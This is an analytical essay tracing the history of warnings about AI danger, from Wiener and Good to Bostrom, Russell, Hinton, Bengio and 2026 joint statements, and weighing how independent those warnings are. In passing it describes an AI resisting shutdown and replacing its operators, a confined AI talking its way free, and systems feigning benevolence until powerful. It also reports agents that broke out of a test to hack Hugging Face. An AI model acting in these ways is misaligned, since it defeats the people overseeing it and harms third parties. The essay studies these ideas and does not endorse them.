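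Wiener warned that some people would hand decisions to machines without asking on what principles the machines decided. He argued that a machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions completely literally, while nothing guarantees that one that can learn will decide as we would have, or even in a way we could accept. He extended the point to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

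The fullest argument is in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article he adapted from a lecture of December 1959. Wiener began with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, from which many concluded that a machine must always remain subject to its makers.

Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as mobility and the number of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat Samuel. Samuel published a reply rejecting Wiener's conclusions. Wiener later conceded in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. The concession does little to weaken his argument, which required only a machine whose maker could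 not foresee its moves.

Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it was no more intelligent, because we might understand what it was doing only after it had finished. He compared us to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help people who don't know that it is time to use it. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles nobody wants, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

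Wiener's main example was nuclear war. His argument goes like this:

1. Governments may well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.
2. Such a machine has to learn from experience, and nobody can give it experience of real nuclear wars. Enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and in any case the weapons would have changed by then.
3. So its programmers must train it on a war game, with rules that say what counts as winning.
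4. The machine will pursue victory as the rules define it and take no account of anything else.
5. If the rules don't match what we really want, the machine is likely to win on points at the cost of everything we care about, even national survival.

The fifth step depends on how likely the rules are to be wrong, and in *God and Golem* Wiener gave reasons to think this very likely. Armies' war games have always lagged behind the facts. By 1964 nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so no experts could correct the rules. People who guessed that the damage would be smallest could present themselves as patriots, and generals and missile companies had their own reasons to prefer such guesses.

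Wiener also explained why foresight would not be enough. We usually get what we want by feedback, checking our progress as we go and turning back if necessary. If we build the whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, we have to foresee every step instead. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He considered fail-safe devices useful against dangers that somebody had already recognised, but of very little value against others.

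This is a good argument for AI danger, given its assumptions, but it is narrower than people who cite Wiener tend to suggest. The machine in it has no goals of its own and cannot design a better machine, and any deaths would come from nuclear weapons. A government could avoid the problem by not letting a machine decide whether to launch them. Wiener also expected that, for a long time, the brain would remain superior to machines at some level.

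Wiener also made a more general argument. We want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he said, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Many clever Greek slaves must have run the affairs of their less intelligent Roman masters, and as machines improve, they should come to run ours. This argument is much weaker than the one about the war game, because the Greeks had wishes of their own before they were enslaved, and Wiener does not show that a machine would have any.

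### Whether Wiener needed his stories

Wiener named more literary sources than Turing did. He used Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to illustrate the danger of a command that nobody can cancel in time, the tale of the fisherman and the djinn to illustrate a power better left unreleased, and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" to illustrate a wish granted literally. In *God and Golem* he also mentioned Čapek's robots as the kind of subordinates some masters have always wanted.

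These stories were probably more than decoration for a general audience, because Wiener may well have got the idea of a literal-minded servant from them. They come after the war game in the *Science* article, but he had already divided machines into those like the monkey's paw and those like the djinn in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, years before Samuel published his program. The stories contain nothing like steps (2) and (3), in which a learning machine has to train on a substitute because the real thing would be fatal. The point about feedback came from control engineering, where Wiener had been working for years.

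Wiener was more critical of Butler. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that he was underlining Butler's warning, but told readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. In his view, nobody in Butler's time could have understood how automata behave, so Butler's statements were closer to figures of speech than to science. In the 1960 article, Wiener complained that people had flatly contradicted Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. He added that the machines Butler knew had only power, whereas the new ones also had some capacity to think and communicate. Later in the article, he wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer.

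Wiener therefore knew Butler's conclusion and accepted it, but thought Butler had lacked the grounds to justify it. This is close to Goldman's case of a person who hears an opinion and agrees only after thinking it through. Such agreement adds some evidence if Wiener would have rejected Butler's conclusion had the reasoning failed, and his readiness to criticise Butler suggests that he might have. However, he had already heard of the idea of a machine takeover when he came to accept it.

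### Good's explosion

Good stated the danger most bluntly of the three, in a rarely quoted research report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend, he thought, on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

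Three years later, Good described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, and inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978.

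By then Good no longer mentioned extermination. The only conflict he worried about was between machines, and he proposed to prevent it by having a single oracle under United Nations control. He thought that if America and Russia each built one first, the two oracles would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

The famous version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, though some writers date it to 1966). Good argued there as follows:

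1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The inference to (3) is reasonable because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a better designer should be able to improve on it. Step (4) also requires that the improvements keep coming and don't become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

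Good left this premise out of the 1965 passage, but in 1962 he had called it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. In a note he also considered whether people aren't cleverer because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as a business or a country can be too large, but he preferred other explanations. An associate editor of the 1962 volume, thinking of psychical research, added in square brackets that some problems might be so intractable that even a very intelligent machine would take a very long time over them.

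In 1965, Good gave the danger only half a sentence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine will be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He gave no reason in that passage to expect that it would or wouldn't be docile. The novelist Vernor Vinge complained in *Technological Singularity* that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. His complaint is fair to the 1965 passage but not to Good's 1959 sentence about extermination. Good even wrote, in a line quoted on organism.earth, that man's survival depends on building such a machine early.

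So Good gave an argument that an intelligence explosion would happen, but he noted the danger without arguing for it. A reader could accept steps (1) to (4) and conclude, as Good apparently did, that we should hurry.

### What Good had read

Most of the works Good cited in 1962 are technical, and the first is Turing's 1950 paper, which he said had probably provoked some of the early work on learning machines. Its influence shows in Good's plan to train his machine as one trains a baby, with demonstration and with positive and negative reinforcement, much like Turing's child machine with its keys for pleasure and pain. Turing had also suggested in 1950 that a machine might help to write its own programs and change them to achieve some purpose more effectively. Good added the idea of repeating this step, so that a machine that improves machines produces a better improver, and so on.

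In 1962 Good cited only himself for this repeated step. His note on the "explosive development" of science refers to his 1959 report and to a piece he published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcasts. In 1965 he attached three references to his sentence about the intelligence explosion. These do not necessarily point to three earlier discoverers, since both of his 1962 references for the same idea were to his own work.

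Good was open about fiction, though. In 1965 he said it was curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He then described a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. In 1962 he had raised much the same possibility, that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, without mentioning any story. He may have read the story first or noticed the resemblance later. Either way, he knew by 1965 that novelists had made the point before most scientists, and he seems to have seen this more as a failing of the scientists than as a reason to doubt the idea.

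### Who had met whom

Turing and Good knew each other well. Good was chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, according to a book on the reading service Bookmate. Donald Michie, another codebreaker at Bletchley Park, later recalled that he, Turing and Good used to discuss machines that could learn as children do. So Turing and Good had talked about educating a machine to human level and beyond long before either published on the idea. Some of the people who heard Turing's 1951 talk also had ties to Bletchley. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester. Its regular panel included Newman and Peter Hilton, who had worked with each other and with Turing during the war.

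Wiener had less contact with Turing than Good did. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener says he visited England in 1947 and discussed the fundamental ideas of the subject with Turing at the National Physical Laboratory. The two had therefore exchanged ideas, but this does not show that they discussed machines taking control. Turing had already told the London Mathematical Society that February that the computer would replace its masters. Nothing Turing said in 1951 resembles Wiener's argument about purposes and war games. Wiener's *Science* article does not mention Turing or Good, and Good did not cite Wiener in 1962.

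All three could also have learned from von Neumann. In lectures on the theory of automata in 1948 and 1949, he argued that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Good needs roughly this claim for step (3), and it counters the old intuition that a maker must always be superior to the thing made.

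It is harder to say whether Good got the idea there. The history by pedrochaves presents him as building on von Neumann, but Good's 1962 notes cite many sources and never mention von Neumann. Wiener cited von Neumann's theory of games, mainly to explain that real game-playing machines do not follow it. Part of *God and Golem* is about machines that reproduce themselves, which Wiener thought could evolve by natural selection through copying errors. He discussed this as a puzzle about creation and religion and drew no warning from it.

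Von Neumann is a poor candidate for a fourth witness. In 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technological progress accelerating towards a "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The remark is second-hand, concerns technology as a whole, and does not mention machines escaping control. His lectures on automata contained no warning, though they supplied a premise that others could use in one.

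### How many witnesses they make

The correlation between any two thinkers' errors is hard to measure, so the effective number of independent witnesses can't be calculated exactly, but rough guesses give a plausible range. For three witnesses, the effective number is 9/(3 + 2S), where S is the sum of the three pairwise correlations. Turing and Good worked together and shared the picture of an educable machine, so their errors might have a correlation of 0.6. Wiener's errors might have a correlation of 0.2 with each of theirs, because all three were mathematicians looking at the same few computers. The effective number is then 9/5, or 1.8. It is about 1.5 if the correlation is 0.8 between Turing and Good and 0.4 between Wiener and each of them, and about 2.1 if those correlations are 0.4 and 0.1.

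The three men therefore count as about two independent witnesses, with Wiener as one and Turing and Good together as slightly more than one. That count is generous, because the formula treats each man as an equally good witness to the same claim. On whether machines would take control, Turing wrote one sentence that may be partly a joke, and Good wrote a proviso and a few lines in an IBM report.

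The count of independent warnings also depends on the mechanism. Only Good argues for an intelligence explosion, drawing partly on Turing. Wiener's war machine does not need to be cleverer than its owners. Wiener gives the main warning about goal misspecification, which Turing does not mention in the broadcasts. Good remarked in June 1959 that machines must have the aim of serving human beings, six months before Wiener gave the lecture on which the *Science* article was based, so he could not have taken the idea from either. He could easily have read Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, though, which had been in print since 1950.

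## Heirs and late converts, from Vinge to Hinton and Bengio

Turing, Wiener and Good count as about two independent witnesses. The usual lists look more impressive because they also include people who wrote from the 1980s onwards. Some inherited the warning from Good, or from someone who had read him, and found the argument convincing. Others spent decades building AI systems, did little about the warning, and then changed their minds, often because of something they had seen in their own field.

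It helps to ask whether each of them would have believed in AI danger if the earlier literature had never existed. Nobody can answer with certainty, but citations and first-person accounts make some answers much more likely than others. People who would not have reached the belief without that literature can still add some evidence, provided that they would have rejected the argument if it had been bad.

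### Good's readers

Vernor Vinge taught computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Burden and colleagues (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that his 1993 essay on the technological singularity draws heavily on Good's account of the intelligence explosion. Vinge said more than Good about what might follow, including the physical extinction of the human race. He also argued that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

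Good had made a similar point about the off switch in a 1970 paper, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes in a timeline of early ideas about AI catastrophe. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could recommend its own operators and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, so that nobody would switch it off.

Vinge may have concluded on his own that nobody can predict the future beyond the creation of machines more intelligent than us. In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalls trying to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and falling over an abyss, a problem he thought we face whenever we consider creating such intelligences. But an unpredictable future might turn out very well, and Vinge quoted Good for the idea that machine intelligence could run away.

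Other writers who appear to have reached the concern independently had read Good. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. The first half of that sentence repeats Good almost word for word.

The roboticist Hans Moravec is harder to classify. In 1988 he wrote that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with us, and so would threaten our existence. This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and Moravec could have reached it from robotics and Darwin. He still wanted to build such machines quickly, because he expected a virus or an asteroid to eventually destroy a less capable civilisation.

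### Yudkowsky and the extropians

The extropians mailing list began in 1991 as a forum for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Muehlhauser writes that its members proposed many of the ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. The members had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the online archive seems to start only in 1996, so outsiders can't check who thought of what in the first five years. Two former members with similar ideas may have got them from the same conversation, even if neither cites the other.

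Yudkowsky, who read a lot of science fiction as a child, has said he got the idea of the singularity from Vinge. Vinge's passage about the abyss immediately convinced him that Vinge was right and that he would spend his life on the subject. Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute Yudkowsky founded, describes a very similar moment on first reading Good's paragraph about ultraintelligence. Neither man can have checked the argument thoroughly that quickly. A reader who agrees at once has probably not noticed that Good's paragraph leaves out the premise that the improvements keep coming.

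In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen of them replied, including the transhumanist Max More. Yudkowsky thought More had underestimated how different an AI would be from humans, and this disagreement led him to write a draft that by 2000 had become his first long work on how to build a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky did not inherit his alarm so directly. Burden and colleagues write that he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. The institute later turned from building AI to the safety problems of advanced AI, though they can't say exactly when. Yudkowsky has since written that he first assumed a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. He therefore started with a conclusion much like Good's, that people should hurry, and gave it up even though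 he had built an organisation around it. This shows that he could reject part of what he had learned from his predecessors, which makes his agreement with the rest slightly stronger evidence.

Other people knew the same literature and were not alarmed. Hanson was on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky but expects any takeoff to be much slower than Yudkowsky does. The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepted the singularity and looked forward to it. So at least some readers of Good and Vinge judged the arguments for themselves.

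### Bostrom

Nick Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics and AI in Sweden. In 1995 he joined the extropians list, where he learned about AI's long-term prospects. His 1998 paper "How Long before Superintelligence?" was about when superintelligent machines might arrive, so Muehlhauser leaves it out of his timeline of ideas about AI danger. Bostrom wrote about AI as a threat to human survival a few years later, and by 2004 or soon after, he was an adviser to Yudkowsky's institute.

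Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent system with the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists interference because that would mean fewer paperclips. Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem. The system can never be quite certain it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

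The example rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to realize on its own that making paperclips is not worth sacrificing a planet. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and someone can be good at all of these while wanting something stupid.

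Burden and colleagues treat Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the culmination of this period because it collects ideas that had built up over the previous decade. Reviewers also saw a shared tradition. Goertzel (2015), for example, discussed the book together with one by Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from inside the tradition, acknowledge it too. They begin a chapter on the intelligence explosion by listing others who had discussed it, from Turing and Good through Minsky and Vinge to Yudkowsky.

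By their own accounts, Yudkowsky and Bostrom would probably not have held these views in anything like this form without the earlier literature, and Vinge would have held only part of his. An invented example shows how much evidence such heirs can still add. Suppose Good's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each of three later readers accepts it with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't. Each acceptance multiplies the ratio by 1.5. Someone who first gave the danger a 5 per cent probability would then give it about 35 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if Good and the three readers had all reached the warning independently. Each additional reader who considers the argument and rejects it divides the ratio by 1.5, so two such readers would lower the 35 per cent to 19.

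### Minsky's afterword and Omohundro's drives

In 1984 Marvin Minsky wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. He started from the idea that it is dangerous to let servants choose how to achieve our goals, because we may not discover that they have misinterpreted those goals until it is too late to turn back. His examples included the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, both of which Wiener had used. Minsky could easily have taken the point from Wiener, since they overlapped at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the stories are famous enough that two people might choose them separately.

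Minsky then added a reason that Wiener had not stressed. He thought our goals are themselves ambiguous, although we like to think that we know what we want and only have trouble expressing it. A sensible first wish to a genie, in his view, would therefore be to ask what we want most. If he is right, clearer instructions to a machine can't fully solve the problem, because there may be no definite wish behind them.

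The last danger Minsky described was a program designed to make itself more and more powerful. He wrote that the slightest accident of careless design could lead such a machine to put its goals ahead of ours. He therefore combined Wiener's worry about goals with something close to Good's worry about self-improvement. He was outside the line of influence from Good to Bostrom but connected to it through Vinge. His point about ambiguous wishes fits his own work on the mind, and he might well have reached it without Good or Wiener. But he wrote the afterword for a work of science fiction and illustrated it with several others, so it is weak evidence against the view that the fear comes from stories.

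Stephen Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) supplied something that Wiener's comparison with slaves had lacked, a reason to expect a machine to resist its owner even if nobody gave it any wish for freedom. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. Suppose an AI system has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it.
2. For almost any goal, the system will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, improves itself and acquires more resources.
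3. So such a system will tend to seek these things, whatever its goal, unless its designers prevent it.

Bostrom later developed this as "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues used it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) to distinguish their worry from stories of robot rebellion. They argued that an AI could harm us without resenting us, because it may have other uses for the resources we need to live. They also expected some unsafe systems to pretend to be benevolent until they were powerful, since people would otherwise destroy them.

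Omohundro was in contact with the line before his paper appeared. Yudkowsky and colleagues list a talk on self-improving AI that he gave in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, their institute's conference. So he belongs on the line socially, and his interest in self-improving machines may have come from it. Still, any reader can check steps (1) to (3) of his reasoning without trusting him or knowing whom he had met. Good had earlier described one instance of the same idea, a machine that replaces its operators, but Omohundro explained why the idea would apply to machines with very different goals.

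The weak point is step (1). Burden and colleagues say that people are the most generally intelligent beings we know of, and that they do not obviously act to maximise anything. It is unclear whether advanced AI would. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom all reasoned from much the same picture of a rational agent, so if that picture is wrong for the machines people build, all three are wrong for the same reason.

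### A resemblance to Wiener

In 2013 a LessWrong contributor wrote that he was struck by how closely parts of Wiener's 1960 article matched what the forum had been saying about AI. If Yudkowsky had reached Wiener's conclusion without knowing of it, their agreement would be a good example of independent convergence. The contributor's surprise shows that he had not expected to find these ideas in Wiener, but it is little evidence of what Yudkowsky had read.

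He also studied Wiener deliberately. In a second post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, he explains that he did so for a project at Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone who searches old books for parallels to a theory will probably find a few, especially if the parallel is a tale about a wish that goes wrong, since such tales were familiar long before computers. Yudkowsky could have met the idea in Minsky, in science fiction or in a children's book.

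The second post contains slightly better evidence that Yudkowsky did not simply copy Wiener. Wiener expected automation to cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and he tried to warn union leaders. Yudkowsky had just published an argument against that view. Someone who had taken his opinions about machines from Wiener would be less likely to dispute one of Wiener's main predictions. But people often borrow one idea from a writer and reject another, so the disagreement is weak evidence.

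### Russell and the standard textbook

Stuart Russell is often cited as an insider who came to accept the danger. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. The first edition, in 1995, closed with the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, and gave no firm answer. The third edition, published at the end of 2009, discussed the danger at greater length and referred readers to Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Russell therefore knew the literature before he began to warn the public, around 2013 and 2014.

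In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blames the way his own field defines its task, which is to build machines that optimise an objective people supply. He thinks people can't do this reliably, and he credits Wiener with having seen the problem. Russell had made a more technical argument in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. When a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be terrible if we care about one of them. This is a better argument than the story of King Midas because a good engineer would recognise the behaviour from ordinary optimisation problems.

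Russell's most original contribution is a proposed remedy, which is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. If someone then reaches for the off switch, the machine can take this as evidence that it is doing something wrong, and so has a reason to let the person switch it off.

Russell might have worried about AI without the earlier literature, since he asked in 1995 what would happen if the field succeeded, but he openly took his central argument from Wiener. He is better described as an heir who was unusually well qualified to find a mistake in what he inherited. He also had a reason to look for one, because accepting the argument meant criticising the approach his own textbook taught.

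### Hinton's digital copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that.

Hinton's most distinctive reason concerns how machines learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a network, train each on different data, and share the resulting changes in connection strengths among all of them. Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections. We have to put what we know into words, and the listener has to learn it again.

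Hinton came to this view through a research project on running neural networks on cheap, low-power hardware. Each machine would learn to exploit its own physical quirks, so what it learned would be useless to any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. Comparing these machines with ordinary digital computers, he came to think that digital intelligence might be better than ours. A Google system's ability to explain why jokes were funny also impressed him.

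This reason had already appeared in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which lists memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds and describes a vast number of copies that regularly synchronise what they have learned. But Hinton did not need to get the idea from Bostrom, since pooling changes across copies was already a common way to train large networks. His view of how capable machines could become very probably passes the test of independence.

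It is less clear whether Hinton came independently to doubt that people could control such machines. He already had that doubt in 2015, when *The New Yorker* reported a conversation he had at a meeting that Bostrom also attended. He did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he had accepted this part of the warning years before his public change of mind, and he had met Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. In 2023 he also argued that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon see that gaining more control helps with almost any of them, which is essentially Omohundro's step (2). Shared learning could make machines very capable, but it gives no reason to expect them to want something we don't.

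### Bengio's change of date

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In an August 2023 essay, he wrote that he had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries. After ChatGPT appeared, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Bengio had known at least one of the main arguments for years. In 2019 he joined a public Facebook exchange in which Russell argued that a machine told to fetch the coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bengio asked LeCun, who dismissed the worry, to respond to Russell's point. In the 2023 essay, Bengio admitted that it is hard for researchers to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm. His other writing from that year relies mainly on misspecified goals and on self-preservation as a means to other ends, both familiar by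 then.

Bengio therefore does not pass the test on the arguments for danger. He did add a judgment about timing, and he knew the technology as well as anybody. His admission about pride also makes it less likely that he believed the warning because he wanted to, since his reputation gave him a motive to resist it.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds within months of each other, after seeing the same generation of chatbots. They had worked on the same kind of network for decades and knew each other well. If the chatbots had been less impressive than they looked, both men would probably have made the same mistake, so their conversions are much closer to one piece of evidence than to two. LeCun, with almost the same training and evidence, did not change his mind. However, Hinton and Bengio were better placed than Turing or Good to judge how soon machines might match people. Good had almost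 nothing to base his guess of 1978 on, and it was wrong by decades.

### The joint statements of 2026

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies as signatories on its website. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

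A signature on this letter is weak evidence of what the signatory believes. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits helped organise the letter and that the signatories' personal comments differed sharply. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

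The number of names is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. If the errors of any two signatories have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent witnesses among all 1,171 is just under two. A correlation that high is plausible for people who work in the same few companies, see the same internal results and may share a culture. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know something the academics don't, or the companies may attract and encourage people who already expect such growth.

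The 76 personal comments are more useful than the signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a race towards an intelligence explosion and compares it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, in terms close to Good's. Matthew Rahtz of Google says the recent pace of progress has shocked him, even after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do. Rahtz could have observed this without having heard of Good, but his comment is only about the speed of progress.

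In September, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on the same subject. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), its 22 authors include three Turing Award winners. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song of Meta had also signed the July letter, and Hinton and Bengio had been warning the public since 2023. The paper is also linked to the older line through the research centre GovAI, which lists it among its publications and began as a programme within Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

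Good had no figures in 1965 when he assumed that machines able to design better machines would do so again and again. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, gives figures for the beginning of such a process. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were doing 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Only thousands of people now work on frontier research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. Qubit reports that, in some models, progress could become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation.

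The paper also addresses the premise missing from Good's 1965 passage, citing preliminary evidence suggesting that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns to research. That evidence is still preliminary, and the figures on automation come from companies describing their own work. But it is a different kind of support from another famous name, because other researchers can in principle check the measurements, and once they have, the signatures add very little.

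Measurements of automation don't directly show what the machines will pursue. Stan reports that, for evidence of this, the authors cite an incident in July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that its models were extremely focused on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might host the solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored. On either account, they pursued success in the test in a way their makers had not intended. The incident is a real case resembling Wiener's imagined machine that wins on points.

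How much evidence a joint statement adds depends on what its signers already believed. Hinton would probably have signed a warning in 2026 whatever the new figures showed. If the probability of his signing was 0.98 with a real danger and 0.95 without one, his signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A former sceptic who would sign with probability 0.10 if the danger is real, and 0.02 if it isn't, has a ratio of 5. LeCun would have been such a person, but he took no part in the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

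Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is the best candidate among the authors. In 2009 a panel he had convened as president of the main American AI society reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and in 2015 he told the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI. His name on a paper that warns of both an intelligence explosion and loss of control is therefore better evidence than Hinton's or Bengio's, although we can't tell from a paper with 22 authors which of its arguments changed his mind.

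## Warnings from outside the English-speaking world

Nearly everyone on the usual lists of people who warned about AI wrote in English and could have read the others. A Polish or Chinese thinker who reached the same warning without reading them would be stronger evidence of independent convergence than another colleague of Bostrom's. But ideas also spread through translation, and Wiener's books were translated early, so it matters what each foreign author had read, and when.

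### How cybernetics reached the Soviet Union

In May 1950, a year before Turing's broadcasts, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, mocked the American fascination with "thinking machines". Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) connects his article with a *Time* cover that showed a Harvard computer and the words "Can Man Build a Superman?" Agapov thought capitalists dreamed of using machines to replace class-conscious workers and soldiers who could refuse to fight. His explanation is much like today's claim that fear of AI is commercial hype, except that he was explaining away a hope.

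After Stalin's death, Soviet attitudes to cybernetics changed completely. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* describes a movement of scientists and engineers who used cybernetics to attack the dogmas of Stalinist science, drawing on the popular image of the computer as an objective source of truth. They also broadened Wiener's subject to include Western theories of control, information and automata.

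A photograph accompanying Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), a history of Soviet cybernetics, shows Wiener in Moscow in 1960 with the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov. In 1961 a state publisher in Tbilisi brought out *The Human Use of Human Beings* in Georgian as *კიბერნეტიკა და საზოგადოება* ("Cybernetics and Society"). The publisher introduced it in a note as a book about the social consequences of cybernetics. Since people could read Wiener on that subject in Georgian by 1961, it is hard to assume that any later writer on cybernetics in the Soviet bloc had never come across his warnings.

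Readers may not have taken from Wiener what he most wanted to tell them. *Betrothal and Betrayal* (Peters, 2008), a study of the Soviet translation of Wiener, begins with the Italian saying that a translator is a traitor. The movement that Baltic Worlds describes wanted to use cybernetics for reform and would have had little use for a warning about machines that escape control.

### Lem's regulator

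The best candidate for a separate warning from Eastern Europe comes from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. His *Summa Technologiae*, a long essay in Polish on the future of technology, appeared in 1964, a year before Good's famous article. But Lem had already written a book about cybernetics, the *Dialogues* of 1957. Majewski (2019), in *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine*, calls it the work in which Lem's fascination with the subject is strongest. In *Summa*, Lem also describes the harm that automatic regulators might do to society, and he says that Wiener had precisely this in mind in a chapter added to the new edition of *Cybernetics*.

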